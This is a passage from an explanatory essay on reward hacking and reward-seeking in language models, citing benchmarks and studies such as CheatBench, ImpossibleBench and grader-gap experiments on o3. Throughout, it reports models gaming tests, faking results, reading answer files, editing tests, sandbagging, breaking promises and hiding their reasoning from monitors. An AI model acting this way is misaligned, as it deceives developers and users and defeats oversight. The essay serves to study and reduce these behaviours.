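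The Stanford researchers instead compared models with people, and their results reflected much worse on the models. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, real requests for advice about personal conduct. In 39 per cent of cases, human respondents told the person asking that they were in the right. Lee puts the models' average 49 percentage points higher, at about 88 per cent. Some English-language reports say the models agreed 49 per cent more often, which would mean about 58 per cent, but Lee's reading fits better with the 94 per cent reported for one of Meta's models. The researchers also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

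The two measurements are compatible, because a model can avoid gushing praise and still take the user's side in a quarrel. Comparing a new model with its predecessor would reveal another sudden change like the GPT-4o update, but not a bias that both versions share. Finding a shared bias requires a standard from outside the training process, such as the judgement of people who have no stake in whether the user comes back.

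## When the reward comes from tests and automatic graders

Discussions of over-optimisation often cover next-token loss and RLHF but omit RLVR, the training stage in which a program does the scoring. The Romanian outlet Financiarul, relaying an article in Fortune, reports that this stage has grown because pretraining on more human text, once the source of most of the progress between generations of models, began to yield smaller gains. Freely available text also became harder to find, and laboratories moved more of their effort to training with rewards. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, credit large-scale reinforcement learning, including RLVR, with better reasoning and with the rise of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools.

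### One episode of RLVR

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that checks whether a year is a leap year. The model's attempt may include written reasoning, several drafts and some trial runs. A grading program then tests the finished program on 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and returns 1 if all four answers are right and 0 otherwise.

In a common version of the update, the model attempts the same task several times and the training software compares each score with the average. If three of ten attempts pass, the average is 0.3, so each pass counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3. The update makes the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

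The three passing programs may work very differently. One applies the full rule. Another treats every fourth year as a leap year, an honest mistake that would get 1900 wrong. The third just stores the right answers for the four test years. All three count as +0.7 because the grader checks only those four answers.

The exact solution for RLHF given earlier also applies here if developers keep the KL penalty. Every passing attempt scores 1, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. Passes become more common, but the ratio of honest passes to cheating ones stays the same as in the starting model. The figures below are invented.

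| | Honest passes before training | Cheating passes before training | Share of passes that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50 in 100 attempts | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| Hard task | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 1 in 100 | 91% |

Before training, the model passes by cheating equally often on both tasks. After heavy optimisation, nearly every attempt passes, and on the hard task about nine in ten of them involve cheating. A reward model's score can keep climbing, but this score can't go above 1, and the harm is that the model learns to earn it by cheating.

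This calculation treats each task separately. In real training, a habit learned on hard tasks can spread to easy ones, as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy persona, though how readily this happens varies. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes about 750 coding problems, with 26 types of exploit, that it built to study how models learn to cheat. Teaching models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. When they fine-tuned models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily. So RLVR doesn't always teach a model to cheat, even on tasks chosen because they allow it.

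### What tests catch and what they miss

A test suite is a better proxy than a reward model in one respect. Warm or confident wording can raise a reward model's score, but it can't make a faulty program give the right answer. Unit tests are also unaffected by users' taste for agreement, which probably contributed to the GPT-4o update.

Passing a set of tests is evidence only about the cases they cover, and a model that finds a gap in them can exploit it to get full marks every time. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a task in which an agent had to prepare data, train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed that the report contained the right kinds of number and that a file for the program existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly available reasoning model, made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed. In its written reasoning,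 it described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short.

Agents can also reach things that a chat model can't, because they work on a computer that may contain the tests, records of earlier runs or even the answers. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a large log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a list of the entries in a file meant for the grader and copied it in two steps.

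An agent may be able to change the test it has to pass, which a model can't do with the text it predicts in pretraining. NIST, the US standards institute, writes that developers using reinforcement learning must design tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking.

### When cheating costs nothing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that even after finding the answers, the agents kept working together to understand and manipulate the scoring system.

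Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how this test was scored. According to Financiarul, they argue that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. An agent has a 5 per cent chance of solving the task honestly. If it cheats, it has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and otherwise the grader catches it. Honest work is then worth 0.05 on average and cheating 0.20, four times as much. If detection costs the agent c, cheating is worth

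0.20 − 0.80c

This equals 0.05 when c is 0.1875, so honest work has the higher expected reward only if the penalty for detected cheating exceeds about 0.19 of the reward for a success. In general, if honest work succeeds with probability p and cheating with probability q, the penalty must exceed (q − p)/(1 − q).

| Chance of honest success | Chance that cheating passes | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
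| 30% | 20% | none |
| 5% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 80% | 3.75 |

The penalty needed to deter cheating rises steeply as cheating becomes harder to detect. Agents that can solve the task honestly need no penalty, while those that cannot have nothing to lose by cheating. According to the newsletter EHO Musings, nearly a quarter of the tasks in the July test had never been completed by any OpenAI model, and METR concluded that at least 30 per cent were impossible as set. The newsletter points out that the test had a clear criterion for success but no satisfactory way to fail.

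Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the Berkeley researchers who made the test assumed models would look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. According to Knox, though, an agent caught cheating only received the same score it would have got for giving up.

Developers could also reward a model for honestly admitting failure. In the first example, with no penalty for cheating, a reward of about 0.16 for admitting failure would be enough to make honesty score higher than cheating on average, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16 is slightly more than 0.20. This is like giving a model partial credit for "I don't know" in a test of factual knowledge.

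Knox's argument needs care because the July episode was a test, not a training run. A test score doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have reinforced the cheating. The scoring could have influenced the agents only if they considered how they would be scored, or if earlier training had used similar scoring and left them with a habit. In training, the argument holds whatever the agent wants, because the update strengthens whichever approach scores better on average.

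*hacktrace* (2026) compares two ways of penalising cheating in models trained to write code. In some runs, the penalty was too small. Some problems had visible tests that no honest solution passed. Even after the penalty, a cheating pass earned 0.56 or 0.66 points, depending on the method, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08, so cheating remained the best option on those problems. In runs with a heavier penalty, cheating fell to 0.3 per cent with one method and 1.2 per cent with the other.

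Penalties can also fall on honest work. The method based on self-reports deducted an average of 0.6 points from honest passing attempts, while the other method deducted almost nothing. Developers can safely use a heavy penalty only if their detector rarely mistakes an honest program for a cheating one, because otherwise training also discourages honest solutions.

### How often models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) was an early report of such cheating in leading models. The models exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up instead of solving the tasks. When METR asked about these strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them. They understood the intention and still went against it, which limits what one can infer from Barnett's observation that language models usually carry out instructions as intended.

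Rogero's overview for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reproduces METR's figures on how often models from early 2025 cheated under different wordings of a prompt. The cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt and stayed there when METR added "Please do not cheat." It was 95 per cent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 per cent when the prompt said the work would help researchers studying Alzheimer's disease. In newer tests by Phan and colleagues, a reminder to work honestly often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably stop it.

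Researchers have since built benchmarks to measure cheating. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, gives models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, so every pass comes from an exploit and cheating is easy to count. However, Phan and colleagues point out that a model may reasonably decide that a contradictory test is broken, repair it and tell the user. The benchmark also doesn't measure what a model does when an honest solution is available.

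Thaman's benchmark covers that case. Its tasks can be long and tedious, and each has an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. Among 13 models, the share of runs in which the model used an exploit ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72 per cent of those runs, the model's written reasoning gave a rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Each model attempted only 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional cheating.

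The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a design and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of runs, and R1-Zero did so more than 20 times as often. This is good evidence that training affects how often a model exploits tasks, but, as Thaman notes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all the later training differed.

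CheatBench, from September 2026, measures cheating in ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games. In one task, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. Averaged over the ten categories, cheating rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, after seven of its designs were rejected, the earlier Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next step.

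On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* repeats figures from TechCrunch for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 per cent. Three of the models in these figures also appear in CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
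|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Both put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two, so the difference between developers isn't peculiar to one set of tasks. The absolute rates are much less consistent. Gray Swan's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among the models with the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent, whereas CheatBench gives a model of that name 47 per cent. How often a model cheats therefore depends on what it has to do and which shortcuts it can find.

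The amount of cheating reported also depends on what the researchers notice. NIST presents its cheating figures as detections by its current transcript-review tool, not as absolute claims about any model. A person checked every successful case of cheating that the tool reported, but the tool may have missed others.

### Do abler models cheat more?

Rogero sets out conflicting findings on whether more capable models cheat more. According to the software company Cursor, they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding jobs, found less reward hacking in more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so often that METR did not regard the results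 as a robust measure of what the model could do.

Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older and a newer model both cheat on half the tasks they can't solve honestly. On one set of tasks, the older model can't solve 60 per cent and the newer one can't solve 20 per cent, so they cheat on 30 and 10 per cent. A researcher who used this set would conclude that cheating had fallen by two-thirds, even though both models are equally likely to cheat on a task they can't solve. Another researcher who gave the newer model harder tasks, of which it couldn't solve 60 per cent, would find that it cheated on 30 per cent and would see no improvement. Thaman found something like this in real models, some of which almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions.

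The scoring example gives another reason to expect mixed results. A more capable model is more likely to succeed honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it can also be more likely to succeed when it cheats. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

More capable models are also better at finding shortcuts. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. They also cheated less often after finding one, so weaker search skills don't fully explain their lower cheating rates. More reinforcement learning in the newer models is an obvious possible explanation for the rest of the difference, but the comparison doesn't test it.

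Studies also differ in what they count as cheating. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a solution undermines a test of ability, but it is usually sensible for a programmer at work. The wording of a task can also make it unclear what counts as cheating. One chess task asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the task asked agents to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

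The software around a model can greatly change how often it cheats. Phan and colleagues ran six models in their developers' own harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions) and in a general one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6 per cent of the time in Meta's harness and 96.6 per cent in the general one, while Grok 4.6 cheated at almost the same rate in both. A trend line that mixes harnesses could therefore show a jump in cheating between two generations of models that was due only to the change of harness.

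A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at recognising tests. Financiarul reports an outside evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, in about 41 to 51 per cent of cases. If models behaved well only when they suspected a test, they should cheat less when they voice that suspicion. In CheatBench, agents that voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. This offers some reassurance about the low rates, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

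These studies don't support the claim that more capable models generally cheat more, or less, than weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview are both highly capable. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8 per cent, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

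### Repairing tasks and tests

Developers can often remove a shortcut from the task itself. When Thaman made the benchmark's environments harder to exploit, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, without reducing the number of tasks solved. In the log-search task, removing the folder that held the answers was enough to make the same agent do the work honestly. The agent could already solve the task and had cheated because it was quicker. Removing shortcuts doesn't help when a task has no honest solution, so developers also have to find impossible tasks and fix or drop them.

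Other fixes try to detect cheating after it happens. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways to do this in programming tasks. Extra tests hidden from the model helped surprisingly little. A language model judge, which can read a whole program instead of checking a few outputs, was highly effective in unambiguous cases. But if developers use such a judge to give rewards, it becomes another proxy that the model can learn to exploit. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back one training run after agents learned to address reviewers that their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to gain an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

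A model's written reasoning can also reveal cheating, since models often describe their plans openly. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which penalising models for what their reasoning revealed led them to hide their intentions while they kept cheating. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some checks out of the reward, just as they keep some text out of pretraining.

The number of tasks makes this harder. According to Financiarul, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other models to set up and monitor many of them. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told Fortune that checking every scenario for unintended solutions has become more laborious as this training has grown. Blocking one unintended solution also doesn't guarantee that a model will then solve the task as intended. According to Rogero, when developers of the Qwen models blocked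 some ways of looking up existing solutions, the agents tried others.

Still, the low rates for some models from OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers can train highly capable agents that seldom take the shortcuts in a demanding set of tests. This is evidence against the view that RLVR must produce frequent cheating, but it is weaker evidence that developers have removed a general tendency to cheat. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planned. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of their ten categories, but it cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematical research tasks. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in four other kinds of work. These differences may mean that developers have corrected the behaviour mainly in the areas where they looked for it.

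A low rate of cheating can also rise again in later training. Suppose the next round uses a new set of very hard tasks, and the model at first passes 0.8 per cent of its attempts by cheating and 0.1 per cent honestly. If the grader rewards both kinds of pass equally, training will reinforce cheating eight times as often as honest solutions.

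## Whether training on a score makes the model seek the score

Training on a score can shape a model's behaviour without making the score the model's aim. People who still worry about over-optimisation often point out that developers trained even the most considerate chat model on scores, but this does not show that the model seeks high scores. A model that rewrites its tests may just have a habit of doing so, and ChatGPT presumably didn't mention goblins to please someone. To support the claim that a model seeks the score, researchers have to show that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

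### What a reward does to a network

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a well-known case against the motive claim in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. He objected to treating reward as something that a trained system must be after, as a dog is after a biscuit. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training software uses once the model has finished an attempt. In simplified form, the software changes the weights in proportion to

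A × ∇ log P(attempt)

P(attempt) is the probability the model assigned to its attempt, and ∇ log P(attempt) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. A is the attempt's score minus the average, such as the +0.7 for a passing leap-year program. The network doesn't receive A as an input, so it can learn from rewards without representing or seeking them.

Turner wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If developers reward a robot for picking up litter, each update strengthens the computations that came before the reward, such as those for recognising litter, moving towards it and putting it away. The robot will then probably seek out litter. Turner concluded that systems trained in this way "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He also argued that a reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is, so developers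 can't infer a model's values directly from its training scores.

Turner is right about the mechanism, so calling the score a "reward" doesn't show that the model seeks it. But the mechanism alone doesn't establish his prediction, because each update strengthens whatever computations led to a high score, and in some models those could include working out what the grader rewards.

### When it pays to think about the grader

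Language models are trained on text about unit tests, reward models and exam marking, so they can guess how their work will be graded. Suppose a model writing a leap-year program reasons that the hidden tests probably include 1900, handles that year correctly and passes. The training update reinforces both its knowledge of leap years and its guessing about the tests. Guessing what the grader checks helps with many more tasks than knowing about leap years, so the model may come to rely on it over a long training run.

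*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that reinforcement learning tends to produce reward-seeking. OpenAI conducted the study jointly with Apollo Research, which investigates whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

A model gains more by guessing what its grader rewards when the grader departs more often from the user's request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model guesses correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the grader rewards exactly what the user asked for in 95 per cent of tasks, the model passes more often by doing what the user asked. If the grader does so in only 80 per cent of tasks, the model passes more often by guessing, and training favours guessing. A model that guesses correctly 97 per cent of the time would do better by guessing in both cases. The pressure towards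 reward-seeking therefore falls as graders match requests more closely and rises as models learn more about their graders.

### Why training can't tell the difference

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it predicts the grader will reward behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Both then earn the same scores, so the scores do not lead training to favour either one. Similarly, an apprentice whose master praises neat joints may come to care about neat joints or about praise, and his work looks the same either way until he moves to a master who prefers speed.

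Developers can often resolve this kind of ambiguity with more varied tasks. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and the system learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around during training should correct this, because a system that only runs right would miss the coin. But Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates what its grader will reward still gets full marks, however much developers vary the tasks.

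To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at cases that the training scores didn't cover, or change what the model believes about its grader.

### A model taught its grader's mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to seek a reward model's approval. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and marking answers down for suggesting a visit to the doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on about 520,000 made-up paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and similar documents about these mistakes. In the invented background to the documents, they stressed that users did not share the reward models' tastes.

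Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. They removed every example in which any of the other five could have applied, and left those five out of the reinforcement-learning score. A model that had learned only 47 tricks would be unlikely to exploit the other five. The table shows how often the model exploited a mistake when it could.

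| Stage | 47 mistakes exploited in training | 5 mistakes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The rates for the five mistakes left out rose even more than those for the 47. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end by discussing themselves. The trained model wrote such endings even though none of its example answers had contained one.

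When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model did much less of this. So the behaviour came partly from what the model had read about reward models, not just from a general increase in eccentricity. They also used the prompt to tell the trained model about new mistakes that reward models make. For example, a news article would mention that reward models like blocks of computer code, and the model would put one in its answer to a question about solar panels. To check whether the model had simply become more suggestible, they also gave it articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. The trained model was more likely to follow reward models' tastes than those of other groups, while the original model showed almost no difference.

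These results are good evidence that a language model can learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, but weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches this. The researchers gave the model a list of mistakes to exploit, and they produced the example answers by instructing an earlier version to maximise its reward-model score and then deleting the instruction. The model could also acquire the same objective from reinforcement learning without those examples, but that training directly rewarded the model for exploiting mistakes it had read about, a far more concentrated incentive than anything in normal RLHF.

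The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. It noticed some odd behaviour but couldn't rule out that developers had trained each oddity directly, which is hard to distinguish from an underlying objective through conversation alone.

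### Reasoning about the grader

Models also reason about graders without being taught to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the company's o3 model during a period of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

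In one test, the model had to complete a private survey about its desire for power and then send a copy to a safety board. Late in training, the model considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. In another run, it reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward".

Metagaming in the model's reasoning became more common over the training run, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaved as intended. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

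How often the model mentioned being evaluated also depended on the incentives. In one version of a quiz, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, so it had a reason to do badly on purpose. Its references to being evaluated rose significantly over training. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, there was no such rise.

Metagaming matters because it involves a representation of the grader, which Turner's litter robot lacks and which training could reinforce. But a model may think about the grader without trying to please it, just as a person can wonder what an examiner wants and then write what they believe. While metagaming increased in the survey test, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated without a clear trend. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in the training tasks over this period.

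A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of its reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

Anthropic has instead looked for representations of the grader in its models' internal activity. According to results that Højmark and colleagues cite, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore influencing what the model did, although Anthropic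 describes the changes as mostly superficial, affecting style and presentation.

Safety training had very uneven effects on metagaming. The table compares the late o3 checkpoint with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| The quiz, with a reason to do badly | 23.5% | 54.5% |

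In the records test, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which is true.

### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. The obvious method, telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants, may let it recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model had to choose between the preferences of graders and users, and it chose the users' because it expected graders to reward that. A model that seeks reward can therefore appear loyal to users.

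The researchers therefore implanted beliefs through made-up documents, as Marks and colleagues had done. They started with unimportant choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 documents, half describing an OpenAI grader that rewards comprehensions and half describing users who prefer loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

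The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

G is the grader, D is the other party, f is a feature such as comprehensions, and R is how often a copy's output has that feature. Suppose the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them in 70 per cent of its programs, and the other copy in 30 per cent. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither party's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences instead of the grader's would have a negative gap.

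The experiment includes a second party because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law preferred comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model might likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users want it too. This explanation doesn't work if the documents say that users want the opposite.

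To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always matched the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

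A more demanding check used two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Redwood had used RLVR on programming tasks, and both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions changed as follows:

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
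| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't make a model change how it writes lists. The training seems to have taught the gpt-oss model, in particular, to pursue what its grader rewards more generally. Redwood had also thought that this model had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi. So rewarding a model for cheating can strengthen its motive to satisfy the grader as well as its habit of cheating, though the size of the effect differs greatly between models.

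### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used documents describing a conflict between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew across the checkpoints in all three conflicts. The gap changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to any authority.

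The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined programming with a moral dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17 per cent chance that the gap between grader and users had grown. They don't know why the results differ.

They then replaced programming style with honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool to get permission for a programming task, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

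| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A rate that is already near 100 per cent can't rise much further, which limits how large a gap in percentage points can be. For the style tests, the researchers therefore mainly compared log odds. On the promise test, believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. In a test of falsifying records, the late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one.

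Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time. So the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. This is somewhat encouraging, since developers could get honest behaviour from such a model by convincing it that they reward honesty, but the model could become dishonest again if it stopped believing this.

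The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one transcript that the researchers selected as an illustration, the checkpoint wrote that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then concluded that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

### How much the gap proves

One alternative explanation is that the later checkpoints were better at using what the documents had taught them, and they did mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference. The average gap still almost certainly rose in every comparison with the grader. However, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this restriction left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs, which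 weakens the check. The rise also remained when the researchers compared runs with similar amounts of reasoning.

Beliefs implanted through documents may also be weak. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used about 56,000 documents to try to convince an open model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect the model from becoming more broadly misaligned after it learned to hack rewards. They had mixed the documents with ordinary text and put a marker before each one. Højmark and colleagues left out both steps to make the beliefs more prominent. Weak beliefs would tend to shrink the gap, so they are a bigger problem for anyone who finds no gap and concludes that a model isn't seeking reward.

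The o3 results can't show how the released o3 would have behaved, because they come from a single training run without safety training and from mostly short, simple tasks. But reward-seeking also occurs in released models, since the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI released had a 33-point gap. Kimi K2.5's gap was only 2 points before its reward-hacking training, so released models evidently differ a great deal.

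The size of any single gap is also hard to interpret, because the documents about one party might be more persuasive than those about another. Changes in the gap are better evidence. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points after reward-hacking training, and differences in persuasiveness can't easily explain that increase, because both measurements used the same documents.

The gap also compares the grader only with the parties in the documents. Something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than any of them. A gap of 86 points means that a model usually sides with the grader against these rivals on a minor question of style, but this doesn't show that reward is the model's main aim.

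### What a reward-seeker might want

A model can choose the answer a grader rewards in one task without seeking reward in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, disobeying the user to get the grader's reward, but nothing in this behaviour suggests that it was seeking any reward beyond that one.

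In the survey test that OpenAI described, the model wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation". If that accurately described its aim, the model would have no reason to gather resources or avoid being shut down after the conversation ended. It might still lie or tamper with its tests during the conversation.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that the same training could produce. A model might want a high reward for the current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. A model that wants to be deployed could deliberately lower its score if a high score would make deployment less likely, as in the version of the quiz where good results blocked deployment.

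Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect something else, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. They mention an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was certainly thinking about a possible checker, but it wasn't trying to get the highest score. Apollo Research has since reported that GLM-5.3, an openly available model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. A model would need to reason this way to pursue approval for a longer-term aim, but such reasoning doesn't prove that it has one.

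The motive claim is therefore true of some models in a limited sense. Late in o3's capabilities training, the model's beliefs about its grader strongly affected whether it kept a promise, and reward-hacking training greatly increased this kind of sensitivity in at least one other model. Reward-seeking is a current risk because present training methods can produce it unintentionally, though how common it is in released models remains unclear. The experiments only partly contradict Turner's prediction that trained systems wouldn't value reward "intrinsically and primarily", because they don't show whether models want reward for its own sake or more than anything else.

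## Whether score-seeking spreads from graded tasks to ordinary use

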